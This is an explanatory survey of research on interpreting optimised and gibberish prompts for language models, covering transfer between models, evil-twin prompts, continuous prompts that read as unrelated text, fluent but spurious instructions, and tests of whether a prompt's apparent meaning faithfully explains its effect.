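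|---|---|---|---|
| SynContextQA, two search models | 93% | 48% | 90% |
| SynContextQA, five other models | 98% | 54% | 80% |
| SimGSM8K, two search models | 74% | 16% | 31% |
| SimGSM8K, five other models | 88% | 27% | 54% |

The five other models, which include GPT-4o and Llama-3-70B, kept 82.0% of their normal accuracy on the first test and 61.6% on the second. Duan and colleagues conclude that such strings are not a glitch of particular models. The maths results support this conclusion, since the new models kept a larger share of their accuracy than the two search models did (about 42%).

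But the search accounts for only part of the 82.0%. With the shuffled words alone, the five models reached 55% of their normal accuracy on SynContextQA and 30% on SimGSM8K. The search closed about 60% of the gap between the shuffled words and the original text on SynContextQA, and about 45% on SimGSM8K.

### How much of the source text is still there

The garbled version of "The stock price of GoldMine Inc. increased by 20% last week" contains every word of the original except "of", "increased" and "by". The garbled prompt about the girl who collects starfish also keeps her name and all three numbers.

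Some questions can be answered with little more than that. One text reads "EcoGardens launched a new sustainable packaging initiative", and a question asks which company launched such an initiative. The question already repeats most of the text, and the answer is the only company name in the string, so a person could answer it as easily as GPT-4o.

Duan and colleagues included the maths problems because keywords alone should not be enough to solve them. For a more direct comparison, they also kept only the 30%, 50% or 70% of tokens with the most influence on the model's output, with or without random tokens in between. Llama-3-70B solved at most 28% of the problems in these versions, compared with 75% in the garbled ones. The garbled strings therefore seem to contain more than keywords.

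However, the comparison removed information that the garbled strings kept. In the starfish problem, even the version with 70% of the tokens lacks the number 14, so no one could work out the total number of arms. A fairer baseline would keep every number and content word and scramble only the rest. The shuffled words come closer to this, and Llama-3-70B solved 38% of the problems with them. The search clearly did better, though perhaps only by finding a better word order.

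The strings also work much worse without the original words, so they are better evidence that models can find useful words in noise than that models share a hidden language. *How Important is `Perfect' English for Machine Translation Prompts?* (2025) describes a similar case, in which models often still translated when the instruction read "Reaajaky fgo trormm". However, the names of both languages and the sentence to translate were intact, which reveals the task.

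Duan and colleagues argue that models put the keywords back in order. As further support, they trained a probe to recover the grammatical structure of ordinary sentences from a model's internal states, then applied it to a garbled string. They point to a branch of the resulting tree that reads roughly as "EcoGardens proceeded initiative that launched one sustainable pack". This is weak evidence, because such a probe produces a tree for any input, and a large tree can contain a sensible branch by chance.

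### Training on garbled instructions

Duan and colleagues also used garbled strings as training data. They took LIMA, a set of 1,000 instructions with carefully written answers, shortened the instructions with GPT-4 and replaced them with garbled versions, keeping the answers the same. They then trained three base models on the result and compared them with copies trained on the normal instructions. GPT-4o preferred the answers from the models trained on garbled instructions 47% to 52% of the time, so the two kinds of training worked about equally well.

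The controls show how much of this comes from the answers alone. On a collection of standard tests, Llama-3-70B scored 76.0% after training on the normal instructions and 74.8% after training on the garbled ones. It scored 62.7% when random tokens replaced the instructions and 63.1% with no instructions. For Llama-3-8B, the four scores range only from 49.9% to 55.7%. The models evidently learned something from the garbled instructions that they did not learn from random tokens. But no control used shuffled keywords, which might have worked just as well.

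Another experiment suggests that models can get better at reading such strings. After training on garbled maths problems, four models solved 31.8% of new garbled problems on average, compared with 20.6% after training on normal ones. The strings must share features that a model can learn, and perhaps people could too.

### Tests on newer models

No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have tested whether gibberish prompts transfer between current models when a gradient search finds them without starting from natural text. Recent tests mostly use readable prompts, but they are still a useful comparison because they show how well optimised prompts transfer when unreadable text isn't the obstacle.

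In *No Loss, No Gain* (2025), a prompt optimised for DeepSeek-V3 raised that model's accuracy on a geometry task from 62.5% to 97.0%, but raised GPT-4.1's only from 43.0% to 52.0% and Llama-3.3-70B's from 72.5% to 75.5%. The chess study moved optimised prompts between eight models, and the results varied widely by source. The prompt from Jev 1.13 improved all seven other models. The prompt from Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite had helped its own model more than any other prompt did, but it made five of the other seven worse.

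Batorski and colleagues tested fluent instructions that have nothing to do with the task. They took the ones that worked best on OLMo-3-7B and tried them on two smaller models. The table compares the accuracy achieved with these instructions to the accuracy achieved with instructions found on the smaller models.

| Task | Qwen3.5-0.8B, from OLMo | Qwen3.5-0.8B, own | Llama-3.2-1B, from OLMo | Llama-3.2-1B, own |
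|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (maths) | 37.8% | 53.2% | 36.5% | 38.7% |
| MATH500 (maths) | 23.7% | 24.7% | 15.3% | 20.7% |
| MedQA (medicine) | 38.0% | 40.2% | 38.4% | 40.4% |

The researchers say that these prompts generally transfer poorly, but the only large loss is Qwen's on GSM8K. The other scores are low mainly because the models are small. Still, the absence of other large losses doesn't show that the prompts' benefits transferred. On GSM8K, for example, Llama scored between 33% and 42% with various standard prompts, so the prompt from OLMo may have made little difference.

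Even a clear English instruction can work on one model and fail on another, so an autoprompt's failure on a different model doesn't prove that it was meaningless.

### What models share with each other but not with people

Successful transfer shows that several models respond to a string in a similar way, but not that people can predict the response. People might be better at predicting the effects of autoprompts that work on more models, but this is a guess until someone tests it. A researcher could sort autoprompts by the number of models they work on, show them to people without the outputs, and compare how accurately people predict their effects.

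In at least one case, models appear to agree on a meaning that people don't see. In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) added an invented word to Gemma-3-4B's vocabulary and trained only that word's embedding, so that asking for an answer described by the word produced a single sentence. When they asked Gemma for synonyms of the word, one of its suggestions was "lack".

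When Hewitt and colleagues added "Give me a lack answer" to ordinary questions, the average length of Gemma's answers fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. Asked for a tiramisu recipe in this way, Gemma wrote little more than "Mascarpone. Coffee. Ladyfingers. Repeat." The effect was even stronger on Gemini-2.5-Flash, which had never been exposed to the invented word. Its median answer fell from 37 sentences to 4. Hewitt and colleagues call words like "lack" machine-only synonyms.

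Few people would expect "lack" to mean "be brief", even though it is a common English word and its effect transfers, two properties that might seem to make a token readable. However, the experiment was informal, and other odd words in the same sentence might also shorten the answers. Some readers might also guess that a "lack answer" leaves things out. Gemma and Gemini both come from Google, so a test on models from other developers would be better evidence that the association is widespread.

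## Why a readable prompt can still fail as an explanation

Knowing the word "lack" doesn't explain why "Give me a lack answer" makes Gemma write less. Similarly, even if a search finds a whole prompt in fluent English, the prompt may reveal little about how the model arrives at its output.

### Faithful and plausible explanations

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, separate two qualities of explanations that people often confuse. An explanation is plausible if it convinces people and faithful if it accurately reflects how the model produced its output, and it can be one without the other. In their example, a judge sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation. If the explanation is plausible but unfaithful, the judge may rely on reasons that played no part in the prediction.

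An explanation can be useful without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. The highlights would help users decide when to trust the model, even though the highlighted tokens would have nothing to do with its output.

They conclude that human judgement cannot measure faithfulness, because people who already understood the model would not need an explanation. The experts' labels in the labelling study are therefore evidence of plausibility. Only the comparison with each token's working substitutes connects the labels to the model's behaviour.

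Researchers usually test faithfulness by changing the input. If an explanation lists certain tokens as important, deleting them should change the output, and keeping only those tokens should preserve it. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that such tests rely on the assumption that each part of the input contributes independently. This is often false for autoprompts, since redundant tokens can hide each other's influence in a deletion test and the order of the tokens matters. A list of important tokens leaves out these interactions, so it can explain the prompt badly even if it is right about every token.

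Jacovi and Goldberg also doubt that any explanation will be completely faithful, because it simplifies the model and is bound to be wrong about some inputs. They suggest asking how faithful an explanation is, and for which tasks and inputs. By this standard, an incomplete reading of an autoprompt is acceptable as long as it is clear what the reading covers.

### Many prompts for one output

A search keeps a prompt because it leads to the target output, whatever the prompt seems to be about. If only one in a trillion of OPT's 3 × 10²³ possible five-token strings produced a given target, about 300 billion prompts would still work. Some might describe the task and others something else, but most would probably look like gibberish. A task-related word may therefore appear in an autoprompt because the output depends on it, or only because it was in one of the many strings that worked.

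### Continuous prompts that spell out unrelated text

The most extreme evidence comes from continuous prompts, which people sometimes try to read by replacing each vector with the token whose embedding is closest. In *Prompt Waywardness*, Khashabi, Lyu and colleagues (2021) tested whether the resulting text has to describe the task.

They used GPT-2 Large, five classification tasks and 62 texts that had nothing to do with those tasks. Of these texts, 32 were instructions for other tasks and 30 were random sentences from the Pile. For each combination, a program searched for a continuous prompt that did the task well while staying close to the text:

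loss = task loss + γ × distance from the embeddings of the text

The researchers usually set γ to 0.01. For comparison, they also ran the search with γ at zero, which let the prompt move anywhere.

| Task | Accuracy, free search | Accuracy, close to unrelated text | Word overlap with that text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, two classes | 92.4% | 91.9% | 98.1% |
| Film reviews, five classes | 50.3% | 49.3% | 94.2% |
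| News topics | 88.1% | 87.3% | 97.4% |
| Subjective or objective sentences | 90.5% | 89.2% | 95.9% |
| Kinds of answer a question needs | 88.0% | 86.0% | 86.1% |

An overlap of 94% usually means that one word differs. One prompt sorts news articles with 89.2% accuracy, but its nearest tokens form an instruction to draw a conclusion from two facts. Another rates film reviews but reads as a line of computer code.

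When a prompt doesn't match the unrelated text exactly, the word that differs can be informative. In both published examples for five-class film reviews, the first word to change becomes "terrible", one of the class labels. In one of them, "passive sheep" becomes "terrible sheep", and accuracy is 53.6% instead of 51.2%. Still, the prompts that match the unrelated text exactly work nearly as well.

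Khashabi and colleagues also tried five correct descriptions of each task. Compared with the free search, these lowered accuracy by 1.6% on average, close to the drop of about 1.5% with unrelated texts.

The toy vocabulary from the first section shows how prompts with the same reading can have different effects. The embedding of *moon* is at (2, 1), where the loss is 2.3 and the target has a probability of about 10%. A continuous prompt can be at any point, and (4, 1.3) and (3, −0.5) also read as "moon" because both are closer to *moon* than to *cup* or *night*. Their losses are 1.87 and 3.08, which correspond to probabilities of about 15% and 5%.

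A real embedding has far more dimensions, so a search has many more ways to improve a vector without changing its nearest token. Khashabi and colleagues suggest that deep networks make this easier because their many layers can amplify a small difference in the input into a large one in the output. In line with this, the loss in accuracy on two-class film reviews fell from 1.2% in the smallest GPT-2 to 0.2% in the largest. The method did not work well with very short prompts, and with only four tokens the overlap with the chosen text was below 60%.

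Khashabi and colleagues imagine a company that sells a continuous prompt for ranking job applicants and shows customers the prompt's nearest tokens, which form a harmless description of the task. The prompt could still discriminate against a minority, and customers might not notice if their tests included few people from that group.

### How far this applies to real tokens

An autoprompt doesn't have this loophole because each token always enters the network as the same vector. The token *moon*, for example, is always (2, 1), so people see exactly the tokens the model receives. The experiment therefore doesn't show that a search could make any English sentence perform any task.

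A search can reward a prompt for doing the task and for being readable. Khashabi and colleagues point out that such a search can succeed on both counts with readable text about another subject, because neither reward depends on whether the text describes the task. Similarly, a search might find an input that makes a model answer "Joe Biden" but doesn't describe him.

They did not test this on discrete prompts, and the argument is strongest for methods that adjust vectors and convert them to tokens afterwards. AutoPrompt and Greedy Coordinate Gradient instead measure the true loss of real tokens at every step. But real words can mislead in the same way. Batorski and colleagues cite Webson and Pavlick, who found that models did well even with irrelevant or misleading instructions.

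### Searching for more readable evil twins

In *Prompts have evil twins*, Melamed and colleagues tried to make their prompts more intelligible in two ways. One was a fluency penalty, which raises the loss of prompts that the model considers unlikely as text:

loss = −(1/n) Σ log P(dᵢ | p) − γ log P(p)

The first term is the usual loss for an evil twin, and γ sets the strength of the penalty. The paper prints a plus sign before γ, which is presumably a mistake because it would favour unlikely prompts. The other method was the reduced English vocabulary mentioned earlier.

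The researchers tested both methods on 100 instructions, starting each search from GPT-4's guess. The table shows how often each method came closer to the original instruction, in KL divergence, than three alternatives.

| Method | Closer than the unrestricted search | Closer than GPT-4's guess | Closer than a search from arbitrary tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fluency penalty | 30% | 81% | 69% |
| English tokens only | 56% | 94% | 92% |

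The fluency penalty usually made the match worse. Limiting the vocabulary did not, since 56% is well within the margin of error of an even split. Evil twins therefore do not need rare tokens, foreign words or unusual characters to work. The limit reduced the number of special characters, but English tokens include many word fragments, which the search could still combine in any order.

The penalised prompts were also closer to the original than GPT-4's guesses in four out of five cases, so a prompt can become more fluent and still match well. But a good match is evidence only about the outputs. Nando Tezoh and colleagues report that the fluency term in this experiment led to prompts that were fluent but not similar to the original question.

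### Sampling fluent questions

Nando Tezoh and colleagues designed *BayesPrompt* to produce questions that are both fluent and effective. Their starting point is Bayes' rule. For a question *q* and an answer *a*,

P(q | a) ∝ P(a | q) × P(q)

A good question should make the answer likely and also be likely as text. The invented figures below illustrate the benefits and limits of requiring both.

| Prompt for the answer "Roger Federer" | P(a \| q) | P(q) | Product |
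|---|---|---|---|
| A jumble of tokens | 0.9 | 10⁻⁴⁰ | 9 × 10⁻⁴¹ |
| The original question, about Wimbledon titles | 0.6 | 10⁻¹² | 6 × 10⁻¹³ |
| A question about the best male tennis player | 0.5 | 10⁻¹¹ | 5 × 10⁻¹² |

The jumble scores far lower than the other questions, although it makes the answer most likely. But the rule also ranks the question about the best player above the original one, only because it is more ordinary. P(q) measures how natural a question is, not why the model gives the answer.

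No program can calculate the product for every possible question, so the method takes a sample as follows.

1. A model trained on reversed text writes a first question, working backwards from the answer.
2. The program proposes a small edit. It replaces one or two tokens 60% of the time, and inserts or deletes a token 20% of the time each.
3. It compares the products for the new and old questions. Leaving out a correction for how likely the program is to propose each edit, it accepts a better question every time and a worse one with probability new product / old product.
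4. After many rounds, it keeps the last question.

On the 371 question-and-answer pairs mentioned earlier, the *BayesPrompt* questions were more fluent than those from the other methods, and they made the answers only slightly less likely than the original questions did. A language model judged the four methods' questions and picked the *BayesPrompt* question as the most plausible for 329 of the 371 answers. This comparison was uneven because the other three methods started from random tokens instead of a fluent question.

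One question for "Roger Federer", "who won the world's best men's player award in 2018 tennis wikipedia page", doesn't mention Wimbledon or the number of titles. For "Sebastian Vettel", the method produced "who the most professional racing driver is in the current century", while the original question asks about a particular race. In two of the four main examples, the answer listed next to the new question isn't the intended one.

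The researchers measured fluency, the probability of the answer, and the judge's opinion of plausibility and grammar, but they did not test faithfulness. The model might answer "Roger Federer" because of the word "tennis" alone, regardless of the rest of the question. Changing "men's" to "women's" would be a simple test. If the model still answered "Roger Federer", it could hardly be responding to the question as a person would understand it.

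### Translating vectors into words

In *Learning to Translate from Soft to Hard LLM Prompts*, Kongsomjit, Goyal and Whitehill (2026) trained a model to describe continuous prompts in words. They first made a continuous prompt of 20 vectors for each of several hundred language tasks that came with written instructions. They then trained a copy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to produce each task's instruction from its vectors.

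For each new task, the researchers generated ten descriptions, kept the one that worked best on the training examples, and gave it to the original model as an ordinary prompt. They scored the answers with ROUGE-L, a measure of word overlap from 0 to 1. The continuous prompts scored about 0.7 and the descriptions 0.22, or 32% as much. An earlier method, InSPEcT, reached 13%. About 84% of the descriptions did at least as well as a generic prompt with no information about the task, and 25% did at least as well as the written instruction.

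The written instructions scored only about 0.2 on the training tasks themselves, which makes the 32% less disappointing. Even a correct description of a task apparently lacks much of what makes a continuous prompt effective. Some of the missing information may be about the form of the answers, since ROUGE-L rewards matching words.

Descriptions can also be fluent but completely wrong. The translator correctly described a continuous prompt for sorting film reviews into two classes as a choice between positive and negative. For a prompt that sorted reviews into five classes, it produced an instruction to label sentences as invitations, requests for retweets or information. Both descriptions are clear and specific, so someone who didn't know the tasks couldn't tell which was correct.

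This study partly tested faithfulness. A description that works as a prompt must contain some information about the task, which a plausibility rating can't establish. But Kongsomjit and colleagues acknowledge that their translator learned to describe what the task is, not how the model solves it. All its training targets were task instructions. Jacovi and Goldberg warn that a similar system, a text generator trained on written explanations, learns to produce plausible explanations with no guarantee that they are faithful.

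### When the best prompt looks wrong for the task

The problem is easier to see when researchers know exactly what data a model learned from. *Why Is Prompting Hard?* (Wenliang, Ruoss and colleagues, 2026) studies models that predict coin flips. In one setup, every training sequence comes from one of two equally common coins, which land heads 20% and 70% of the time. The prompt is a short series of flips meant to make the model predict as if it had the 70% coin.

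The obvious prompt would be about 70% heads, but the best one is all heads. The model has to work out which coin it is dealing with, and the odds in favour of the 70% coin are

odds = (0.7 / 0.2)^heads × (0.3 / 0.8)^tails

Each head multiplies the odds by 3.5 and each tail by 0.375, so a tail counts as evidence for the wrong coin, even though the right coin lands tails 30% of the time.

A model with different training data would respond differently. If every bias from 0% to 100% were equally common in training, the ideal prediction for the next flip would be

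P(heads) = (heads + 1) / (flips + 2)

The table applies these formulas to three prompts.

| Prompt | Probability of the 70% coin | Predicted chance of heads, two-coin training | Predicted chance of heads, training on every bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| HHHHH | 99.8% | 69.9% | 85.7% |
| HHHHT | 98.3% | 69.1% | 71.4% |
| HHHTT | 85.8% | 62.9% | 57.1% |

Given the prompt HHHHH, the model predicts heads about 70% of the time after training on the two coins, and 86% of the time after training on every bias. Nobody could work out either effect from the prompt alone, and most people would take it to mean that the coin always lands heads.

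Wenliang and colleagues tested every possible prompt up to a set length, so a poor search can't explain these results. They also looked for the best prompt using limited samples of the task, as researchers must with language models. In the two-coin setup, they often selected the wrong prompt this way, and more data did not always help. Many prompts had almost the same loss, just as HHHHH and HHHHT give nearly the same prediction in the table. The exact form of an optimised prompt may therefore be partly accidental.

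They found a similar mismatch in a game with two slot machines whose payout rates were unknown. The training data came from players of different skill levels, and the prompt consisted of eight moves and their results. An expert player's moves made a worse prompt than the best series of moves, which hardly explored the two machines. A handwritten prompt with no exploration also beat the expert's moves, although playing well on a new pair of machines requires some exploration.

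The researchers caution that such simple models cannot predict how large language models behave. They also ran a small test with GPT-2 and Gemma-3, which they trained further on film reviews. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote candidate prompts, and the researchers looked for those that made positive or negative reviews most likely. The best prompt did not always have the same sentiment as the reviews. The search rarely identified the best prompt with 250 reviews and needed about 1,700 to succeed half the time.

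The coin example also provides a faithful explanation of an odd prompt, a formula that shows why heads help, why tails hurt and what any other series of flips would do. The researchers have this formula only because they chose the training data themselves. Even complete access to a language model's training text would not yield such a simple formula.

### Fluent instructions about something else

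In *Spurious Prompts*, Batorski and colleagues searched for prompts that work despite their apparent meaning. Qwen3.5-27B wrote 24 instructions about things like a persona, a ritual or a tone of voice. A filter rejected any that contained words related to the task, such as "number", "equation" and "calculate" for maths problems. The program tested the remaining instructions, kept the best five and had Qwen write 24 variations, repeating this for three rounds.

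The next table shows average accuracy on seven benchmarks in subjects such as maths, medicine and science. The PromptWizard method optimises prompts for a particular task, and the last column gives the best average among seven standard prompts.

| Model | Unrelated instructions | PromptWizard | Best standard prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 42.7% | 39.6% | 43.8% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 37.7% | 34.1% | 37.9% |
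| OLMo-3-7B | 57.8% | 58.1% | 49.4% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 73.2% | 68.0% | 60.1% |

The unrelated instructions were competitive on all four models and clearly best on the largest. In a further test on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, Qwen3.5-27B scored 54.4% with fluent unrelated instructions and 55.2% with prompts that were gibberish except for the few English words needed to specify the form of the answer. This result casts doubt on any reason that someone who saw only the instruction might invent for why a ritual improves mathematical reasoning.

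These remaining words may account for much of the prompts' effect. On GSM8K, a set of fairly easy maths problems, Qwen3.5-27B scored from 47% to 83% with the standard prompts and 92% with the unrelated ones. Differences this large on easy problems may have more to do with how the model writes up its answer than with its ability to solve the problem. In that case, the effective part of the prompt would be readable, but it would be the part about formatting. Formatting is probably not the whole explanation, since accuracy also fell when the researchers removed individual components of the prompts.

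Batorski and colleagues also tried to steer models towards particular answers. To make a model choose option A, they searched for prompts about being first. On GPQA, these prompts made Qwen3.5-27B choose A 99.7% of the time, compared with 92.2% when it was told to pick the first answer and 56.7% with gibberish. The prompts about being first did not name the target behaviour, but their theme was clearly related to it. Fluent prompts did much worse when the target was harder to suggest indirectly. They led Qwen3.5-27B to a prime number in 15.4% of answers, compared with 65.7% for a direct instruction.

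A prompt's theme is therefore sometimes a good clue to its effect and sometimes irrelevant, and readers cannot tell which from the text alone. Even a prompt about the right subject can work for an unexpected reason. In *Textual Gradients are a Flawed Metaphor for Automatic Prompt Optimization*, Melcer, Chen and colleagues (2025) had Claude 3.7 Sonnet improve readable prompts using feedback on example problems. In some runs, they secretly replaced the correct answers with wrong ones.

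If the prompts worked by capturing lessons from the examples, wrong answers in those examples should have made the prompts worse. The researchers found no significant drop in accuracy on science questions, logic puzzles or arithmetic. They had enough data to detect a large drop in most cases, but could easily have missed a small one. They think the optimisation mostly adds general advice, such as to reason step by step or avoid answering "unknown".

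### What a partial reading is good for

An incomplete or mistaken reading can still help someone debug a prompt. Someone who suspects that "Antarctica" in the autoprompt for continents makes the model favour that answer can check how often the model says that places elsewhere are in Antarctica. A developer who wants to know why a garbled prompt leads to a film review might start by replacing "critics". If that guess is wrong, the developer has used only one run of the model.

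Readings also help people form hypotheses. There are far too many combinations of changes to test them all, but a person who recognises "autoimmune" and "antibodies" has a good idea of where to start. This fits Jacovi and Goldberg's view that an explanation only has to be faithful enough for its purpose.

How much a mistake matters also depends on why someone is reading the prompt. A bad guess during debugging is harmless because the next test will expose it. A mistake is far more serious if a company relies on the prompt's apparent meaning to show that its system treats job applicants fairly, since people may then stop testing.

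### Checks for a proposed reading

In the BERT template "supporters studied politicians musician turned", for example, "musician turned" may work as it does in an English sentence and introduce a second career. Alternatively, the words may merely make a few common professions more likely, whoever the person is. Both readings sound reasonable, so a researcher needs tests whose results would differ depending on which is correct.

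| Change | If "musician turned" introduces a career | If the words only favour common answers |
|---|---|---|
| "turned" → "beside" | accuracy falls sharply | little changes |
| "politicians" → "vegetables" | little changes | "politician" becomes less likely for everyone |
| a real person's name → an invented name | the most likely answers change | the most likely answers stay the same |

To avoid hindsight bias, the researcher has to make predictions before seeing the results, and these should specify how the output will change. If two tokens might substitute for each other, the researcher should change them together as well as separately.

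A reading should then hold for inputs that were not used to form it. A template can be tested on new people, including some with unusual professions. An autoprompt for one exact continuation has no slot for a new input, but the researcher can test new replacements or rerun the search from other starting points. If "autoimmune" supplies the topic in one autoprompt, the researcher should be able to predict its effect in another.

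A reading of a prompt must be tested against a serious rival. For autoprompts, an obvious one is the simple rule that the last token and any words related to the output matter most. A detailed reading that predicts no better than this rule adds nothing. If two readings predict the results equally well, the tests are no reason to prefer the one that makes more sense to people. Even a reading that predicts better than its rivals describes only how the output depends on the prompt. The internal differences between autoprompts and natural prompts would still need a separate explanation.
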